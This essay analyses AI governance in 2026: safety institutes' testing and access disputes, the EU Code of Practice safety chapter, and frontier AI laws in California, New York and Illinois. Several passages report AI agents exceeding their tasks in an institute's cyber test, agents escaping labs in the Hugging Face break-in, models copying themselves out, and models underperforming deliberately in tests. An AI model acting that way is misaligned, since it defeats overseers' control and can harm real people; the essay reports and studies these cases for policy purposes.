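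The American centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

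Some people think this could help the centre, because officials close to the president may get it more money and attention. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Secrecy about some results is reasonable, as the Canadian paper argues, but if a centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding dangerous details or has little to report.

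In June the House science committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill proposes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the present sum, according to Ведомости's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The Russian newspaper's headline describes the Republican effort as an attempt to lock in weak regulation, so a more secure centre may come with weaker rules elsewhere. Republicans hope to pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

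### Who decides which models the institutes see

The British institute tests models before release because companies let it. It has no legal power to demand access, and only legislation could change that. This arrangement worked well for nearly three years, until Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute early access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic had never done this before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. If so, Anthropic had also withheld it from the network's other eight non-American members.

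Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an American official said these were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A plausible security argument for the request is that a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous to share before its home government has fixed the weaknesses it might exploit.

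The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to CNA, the director, Sean Cairncross, had been invited months earlier to help manage the American testing centre. So an official who helped run the network's American member also led the office that cut off its British member. The network had no rule against this and no procedure for dealing with it. The American centre had been open about its priorities in February, when NIST said that its participation aimed to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

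Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped the talks, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He didn't mention the network. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

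The institute can fall back on open-weight models, which it can download without anyone's permission. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers shut out by American companies could still see roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. That would help them study trends, but it would come too late to warn anyone about a new release.

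### What the testers found in 2026

On 1 December 2026, the British institute published results from "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that its staff had spent five months building, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The staff gave AI models a foothold on the network and told them to take control of its research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

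The test overstates the danger in some ways, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than planned. But the models might have been more effective with a person steering them or a bigger budget. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

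The result also shows why a fixed budget doesn't reliably protect this work. The test was cheap to run but took months to build, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute can still use it to check which other companies' models have caught up, but not to measure how much better the next OpenAI model is. For that, the staff must build a harder test, and they will probably have to build new ones more often than before.

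Officials used the findings. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the design, told organisations to reassess their risks and to deal with weaknesses in connected systems within hours instead of days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, admitted that the advice was not new but said that the urgency was. This is modest evidence that the findings had consequences, since one government body's test led another to change its warning.

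The institute has also experienced a loss of control in its own testing. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. The testers had given them internet access to match what a real attacker would have. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, and that it could resume most work by 1 October. An institute that studies dangerous models needs the same precautions as the companies that build them, and these also take money and staff.

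The American centre's work in 2026 is harder to judge because its reports are no longer public. It has a role in the administration's plan for testing frontier models before release, but its main visible product of the year is the draft on automated benchmarks.

### Did the neutral name protect the work?

Defenders of the name change can argue that it helped keep the United States in the network. Washington voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel and disappeared from the list of countries advising Bengio's report, yet it stayed in this network and hosted the meeting where the name changed. It had removed "safety" from its own institute's title and would have found it awkward to belong to a network of safety institutes. Nobody can show that it would have left, but it has more influence over the leading developers than any other government, and avoiding the risk of losing it was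 worth accepting a dull name. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, still called the network one of the summits' "most tangible policy innovations" in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026).

The British case also supports the view that an institute's mandate matters more than its name. The institute received an explicit instruction to study the most serious risks when it was renamed, and its testers were still doing so in April 2026, when they measured how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack a weakly defended network. That was three months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't explain why the work continued.

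The network had no such instruction. After "safety" was removed from its name, the members had only the word "measurement" to guide their choice of agenda, and that could cover any subject. They chose one that suited commercial evaluators and offended no government. I don't attribute all of this to the name, since the 2024 statement was already vague and new groups often start with easy topics. The evidence fits an account in which the new name helped keep the members together, while the lack of a specific scope clause let their joint work move away from catastrophic risk.

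Of the four tests, the network fails the one on scope, because its recent texts don't commit it to addressing any particular danger. It does better on output. In February 2026 the British coordinators promised more detailed guidance later in the year, and it appeared in July, though only part of it covers the subject that brought the institutes together. For resources, the network depends on what its members choose to lend it, which is a lot from Britain and much less from the United States. There is no public sign yet that the network itself, rather than one of its members, has changed a decision by a government or company.

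The British institute does meet the standard on scope and output, and it is the best funded of any such body, but its purpose could be diluted too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, set requirements for government buyers and do more research on verification. They argue that it needs a role that doesn't depend on early access to models, which is a fair concern after September. They also acknowledge that helping to build a testing industry would widen its mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. Engineers who write procurement standards would not be available to build the successor to Zero Energy.

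The members have said their next joint guidance will focus particularly on agents. They could limit it to whether an agent completes its task correctly, which is mostly what business buyers want to know. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent testing, told AP that checking only the final result can miss serious mistakes along the way. If the members also explain how to test whether an agent stays within its authorised limits, they would be working on loss of control again, regardless of the network's name.

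## What does the separate safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice protect?

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law regulating artificial intelligence. The code came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The third is only for the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

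Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess four risks for each of these models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Catastrophic risk therefore has a place in EU policy that a summit host can't remove. Other subjects lost some protection as a result. An early draft placed discrimination alongside the severe risks, but a company may now conclude that it doesn't count as a systemic risk of its model.

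### Which companies the chapter covers

The AI Act covers many subjects, from banned practices to software that sorts job applicants. It sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every *provider*, the company that puts a model on the market, must document its model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also assess and reduce severe risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents.

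The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be in this tier. In a statement reproduced with the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the fixed threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and say publicly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

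A fixed computing threshold covers more models each year, which is an unusual form of drift because drift normally reduces a rule's coverage. If the regulator's staff didn't grow as fast as the number of models, it would have less time for each one, and the most dangerous models could get less attention even though the separate track was built to protect that attention.

### From a list of risks to a decision

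Signatories first write a Safety and Security Framework, similar to the documents companies promised in Seoul. They must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They reassess it at least once a year and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached.

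A company then identifies the risks of each model. Its list always includes the four specified risks. To find others, it considers five types of risk taken from the Act and decides which are systemic for that model: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

For every risk on the list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its methods must be at least state of the art and must guard against a model deliberately performing badly in tests. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that staff can find abilities they weren't looking for.

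The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. It may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model or adding protections, and then assess the model again.

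This commitment is close to the promise to stop that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026. Anthropic has signed the code, and this part of the chapter has no exception for companies racing against careless competitors. Each company still writes its own definition of "acceptable", which is a weakness, but it has to justify that definition to a regulator. No company had to do that under the Seoul commitments.

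The protections must withstand people who try to get round them. To prevent theft, companies must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. They must also plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. One listed measure is to run models in sealed environments. The drafters had therefore considered a danger close to the one that OpenAI's agents demonstrated when they got out a year later. OpenAI had signed the chapter by then.

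Before launch, the company writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. The report includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. But it doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch. It only has to submit the report by the day of release, and if it is acting in good faith, it may send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later, so customers could be using a dangerous model before any official has read the report.

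Outside evaluators must also test the model, and they may not depend on the company financially or be under its control. This is stricter than the White House accord of September 2026, which left "independent" undefined. A company can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

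The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. After learning of its model's involvement, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The cybersecurity deadline is presumably shorter than the one for a death because an attack on a network may still be spreading. The company has 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

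The chapter also protects resources inside companies. The executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development, and the people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these duties, focuses on who holds which responsibility because companies most need that clarified. The Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisers. Separating the roles would leave that power in place but give someone senior a reason to object.

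### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The drafting favoured severe risks from the start. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), three of the four working groups dealt only with systemic risk, one each on assessment, technical protections and governance. The fourth covered both transparency and copyright.

The first draft, from November 2024, had a separate section on the types of systemic risk, as the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) shows. The drafters listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation, and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had divided the risks into two lists. Companies had to assess the four risks that appear in the final chapter, but only had to consider those on the second list, which included discrimination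 and other threats to rights.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for the upper tier. The final safety chapter has only ten commitments, but it keeps the four mandatory risks.

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested to the Commission that lawmakers had written fundamental rights into the definition of systemic risk. They argued that a voluntary code's drafters had no authority to make part of that definition optional. Rights groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe made much the same complaint.

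The drafters considered a different part of the same definition to be its core, the requirement that a risk be specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An AI system can reject job applicants because of their ethnicity without being advanced, so on this reading most discrimination falls outside the tier, however serious it is. The drafters also said that they took international approaches into account when choosing the four risks, and that the chapter works alongside other EU laws.

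Both sides had a point, because the definition of systemic risk has two parts. The harm has to affect something on the law's list, which includes fundamental rights, and it has to come from unusually powerful models. The drafters weakened their case somewhat by choosing manipulation, since people can use fairly simple models for propaganda. They also said that a model's reach can make a risk systemic. A biased model with hundreds of millions of users could do far more damage than one with a thousand, even if neither is especially capable.

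The critics got part of what they wanted in the final text. Companies must consider rights when they list possible risks, and the examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. The table compares what happens after companies make that list.

| | The four specified risks | Other risks, such as discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to treat it as systemic? | Always | Only if its own analysis finds that it is |
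| How does it set limits? | Measurable levels of capability | The same, or other criteria if levels don't suit the risk |
| What does the AI Office learn? | Test results, estimates of harm and the reasons for proceeding | How the company chose its risks, plus the rest if it treats this one as systemic |

A company that concludes discrimination is not a systemic risk for its model can skip the detailed tests, outside evaluators and limits for that risk. It still has to tell the AI Office how it reached that conclusion. The AI Office can also send companies information about a neglected risk, and they have to take that information into account.

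Protecting attention to severe risks weakened the Code's coverage of other subjects, although it is hard to say by how much. Limits based on capability fit discrimination poorly, because a model doesn't necessarily become more biased as it becomes more capable. But the drafters could have required companies to test for discrimination without using those limits. They would have needed a broader reading of the law, and probably more time from specialists who were already covering four difficult subjects.

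The drafters recommended a regular review, perhaps every two years, and any review could reopen the list of mandatory risks. Rights groups might then regain a subject they lost from the list in 2025, and a company that finds the rules on loss of control too demanding could seek to change them.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The case for leaving discrimination off the mandatory list depends on other rules covering it. The AI Act has such rules for high-risk systems, including hiring software, but the EU postponed many of them in 2026. Some organisations will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, but only from 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

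The amendments appear to have left the upper tier for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission's power to enforce it began on 2 August 2026, as planned, and the AI Office asked companies about those duties the same month. The rules protecting rights were also originally due to take effect that August, but the postponement put them 16 months behind the rules against severe risks. People who accepted the drafters' reasoning in 2025 could not have known this would happen.

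The EU now protects people against sexual images made without consent much more strongly than a place on the code's mandatory list would have. The code's drafters had mentioned such images only as an example of a risk to consider. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate them, with effect from 2 December and fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

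### Who signed, and who signed only part

The Code had some 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21. Accexible, which was on an earlier Commission list, was gone, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI remained. Many of the others are smaller companies that probably don't have a model in the upper tier. Companies outside the tier may still sign the safety chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

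Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. If the code had been a single document, xAI might have refused all of it, and the AI Office would have had no commitment from the company on severe risks. Authors and publishers can fairly object that separate chapters made it easier for xAI to refuse the copyright chapter. Signing also proves little by itself, and a year later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F for safety.

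Meta refused the entire code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. A company that refused the Seoul commitments was not bound by them, but one that refuses the code must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi wrote. That gives companies a reason to sign, but the regulator may then look less closely at the companies with the most dangerous models, most of which signed. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join.

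### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first information requests followed on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers and has seen the regulator's approach at first hand, wrote that the AI Office had been very cooperative before August and now expected companies to have prepared.

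The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that Chinese firms were among them. Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than 30. The safety questions went to about as many companies as the drafters had expected in the whole tier, so the larger effort on copyright does not seem to have displaced them. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model.

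Resources are a bigger worry. In 2025 the drafters supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in the whole team that implements the Act. The office employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and they also handle matters other than severe risks. Benifei told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough. The drafters complained that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier, because everyone was busy with urgent deadlines.

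Some of their advice took effect. They had asked for a channel through which employees could report wrongdoing, and the AI Office has since launched one, along with a complaints tool. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a panel of independent scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, supports the office. Bengio also chaired one of the code's drafting groups, so Europe's safeguard depends partly on the same person as the Safety Report and the UN panel.

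The AI Office can check little of what companies tell it. Uuk reported that three research and advocacy groups and several researchers raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is now building its own secure test environments, but it also needs access to the models. After American export control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an official told AFP that this could happen again.

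### Does the law apply before a model is released?

The first serious test of the upper tier concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests in October. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) dates the replies to 24 November.

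By 4 December the Commission had not opened its planned formal proceedings, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not fined anyone for breaching the safety duties or restricted a model by then. The clearest effect of the chapter and the law behind it was that two companies had to answer a regulator's questions.

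A fine may depend on whether the Act covers models in testing. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, and Benifei and three other members of parliament say that this leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened at Hugging Face. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

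The signatories' commitments go further than the lawyers' reading. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even during development before release. However, the chapter requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market and again if the company's case for its safety weakens, so lighter tests can be enough during development. A voluntary code also can't extend the law under which the Commission would impose a fine.

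The answer matters more for loss of control than for the other three specified risks. A terrorist generally needs a released or stolen model, but an agent can escape from a laboratory that has never offered it to anyone. If the lawyers' reading prevails, the upper tier will take full effect only after the stage at which all the 2026 break-ins began.

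## Do laws confined to frontier developers hold better than pledges?

In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the first US state law on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. All three laws draw on promises that companies had made in Seoul. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

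These laws have kept catastrophic risk on the agenda better than the pledges did, because lawmakers defined the term and companies cannot revise the definition. But developers still choose most of what goes into their frameworks, and the first major incident after SB 53 took effect fell outside its reporting rules. Congress could also override all three laws.

### What California fixed by definition

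The Seoul signatories left "severe risks" undefined, but California's lawmakers set numerical thresholds. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a *catastrophic risk* under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. BillTrack50 gives weapons assistance, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. A developer can't meet its duty under the law by writing about bias or jobs, and officials can't reinterpret the thresholds to include those subjects.

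The numerical thresholds also exclude some serious harm. If a model contributed to ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people, none would count.

Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that pass two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and a large frontier developer is a company with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

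These companies must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the official digest at CalMatters. The duty to implement it makes this stronger than the Seoul pledge, because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. Companies must also update the framework every year (ZwillGen, 2025) and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use only internally. Employees get an anonymous way to report dangers, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

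California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does not settle how demanding a developer's framework has to be. Less than two months later, Anthropic revised its framework to remove its promise to pause. The state can enforce the revised framework, but it could not stop Anthropic from making the change.

### A veto, a report and a narrower bill

State senator Scott Wiener first tried a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Amendments proposed in a California Assembly committee would have required outside audits from 2028 and let a new state body update the definition of the models covered. Operators of large computer clusters would have had to be able to shut down resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. Mission Local reported that eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of writing to Newsom about a state bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical".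 Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections in June 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law and as the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The expert report let Newsom sign a bill based on advice he had commissioned, and it shifted the debate from liability and shutdowns to disclosure.

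Lawmakers weakened the bill again shortly before passing it. According to a later California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, a change that mattered a year later.

Catastrophic risk kept a place in state law even though few AI bills addressed it. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills in the 2025 sessions, of which only a dozen, about 1 per cent, dealt with AI safety. Another 320 dealt with deepfakes. In a summit declaration, those proportions would have left catastrophic risk about a sentence, but a legislature can pass a law on chatbots without cutting anything from SB 53. California has since adopted separate laws on children's use of companion chatbots and on toys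 with chatbots, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In May 2026, Connecticut put employment, consumer systems and young people's platforms into a separate bill. Bills still compete for committee time and political favours, so the protection is only partial.

### Three states, one model

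Illinois lawmakers largely copied California and New York, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), but added the audits that Newsom's veto kept out of California law. The table draws mainly on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the legislature | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
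| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028, with published reports |
| Employees who report dangers | Protection for staff in critical safety roles; anonymous internal channel | No provisions | Anonymous internal channel with monthly replies; summaries to directors each quarter; state hotline |

Illinois also allows larger penalties for repeat violations, up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Its lawmakers set rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, which the White House accord lacks. However, the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A developer could therefore pass an audit even if its standards were weak.

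California, New York and Illinois all regulate the same few companies, a result that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls "essentially a national framework". If California repealed SB 53, the largest developers would still have duties in New York and Illinois.

### Broader laws in Colorado and South Korea, and no law in Britain

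Colorado's broad law on high-risk AI systems, passed before California's SB 53, has met more resistance. Lawmakers delayed it, and similar consumer protection bills in other states gained little support in 2025, according to MultiState. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI asked a court to block the Colorado law. It had already sued over a California law on training data, as Simpson recounts in *xAI v. Bonta*. Neither lawsuit concerns SB 53. Similarly, xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code. But one company's lawsuits are weak evidence that narrow laws face less opposition.

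South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is a broad law that promotes the AI industry and also sets duties for the largest systems. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, developers may have to identify, assess and reduce risks if a system meets criteria such as more than 10^26 operations in training, state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. The compute figure is the same as California's, but the last criterion concerns rights and does not mention mass casualties.

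The agency, which advises American exporters, expects their most immediate concern to be transparency, which means telling users in advance that they are dealing with AI and labelling AI-generated images and video. This makes sense because far more exporters sell chatbots than train frontier models. The Korean ministry in charge is also generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths. During that time, the safety duties for the largest systems depend mostly on companies' goodwill, as the Seoul commitments did. Still, the broad law enacted those duties in a country that wants to promote AI, and Korean legislators might not have passed them as a separate law.

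Britain has neither a frontier AI law nor a comprehensive one. The Labour government promised in 2024 to bind the developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no frontier AI bill by September 2026. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. This would protect more people, but it would delay frontier duties until ministers had also settled questions about policing, hiring and privacy. The government's promised bill was narrow, so its delay suggests that narrow bills are not easy to pass.

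### Could Congress undo them?

Federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state law. The Senate once voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal to pre-empt state AI laws. In November 2025 the attorneys general of 36 states opposed another attempt, in a defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In December President Trump issued an executive order directing officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws they considered onerous. The Justice Department also set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and joined xAI's case against Colorado, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit* (2026).

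The most detailed threat came in June 2026 from House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, but not how it is used. SB 53 deals mostly with development, so it would probably have lost much of its force. But Obernolte and Trahan defined catastrophic risk with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). They also proposed independent audits every six months, penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and $300 million over three years for the federal testing centre.

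Safeguards against catastrophic risk could therefore have become stronger even as the state laws lost force. The draft's weakness was that its transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, whereas a state law without an expiry date needs no renewal. An AI safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators were considering a *duty of care* for AI companies, a general legal obligation to avoid causing harm, along with federal power to block unsafe models and override state laws. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is reworking another bill with Obernolte, the FRONTIER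 Act, so that it would set a federal minimum and override only less strict state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

A lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that pre-emption gets harder with every state that acts. The laws in Illinois and New York therefore also help to protect California's.

### Will the compute limit go out of date?

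California's compute threshold is fixed, like the EU's, so it will cover more models each year, but the state's revenue threshold will keep most small companies out. The revenue threshold would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell from most of the duties, even if it trained a very dangerous model.

Models that become dangerous with less computation are a bigger problem. The computation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the limit by moving work to the later stages of training, but it could still build a smaller model that learns from a larger one. The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York legislators wrote their 2025 bill to cover such derived models. The state body proposed in 2024, which could have updated the definition, would have dealt with this faster than a new bill can.

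The legislators who wrote the three state laws expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act. In September 2026 Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, KTVU reported. The pact would be another pledge, and they said it would not replace government action.

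### Has anyone been penalised?

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by the start of December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The late amendment that limited some reports to incidents causing actual harm probably helps explain why the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

One possible violation tests the law more directly. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, the campaign group that had tracked the Seoul commitments, alleged in September that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Under the Seoul commitments, that would have been only a broken promise. California could now seek a penalty, but the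 group's allegation doesn't establish a breach.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general law in November, seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders and the surrender of profits, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, he would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the lawsuit.

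The state's complaint also shows how little officials learn when a reporting duty is too narrow. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The lawyers also accuse OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Under a broader duty, officials would have received reports of at least the more serious cases without an investigation.

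The lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted much of this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers are a weak part of that system because, according to the San Francisco Public Press, the final text protects only employees in critical safety roles, leaving out freelancers, board members and thousands of other staff.

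### Do narrow laws suit the largest developers?

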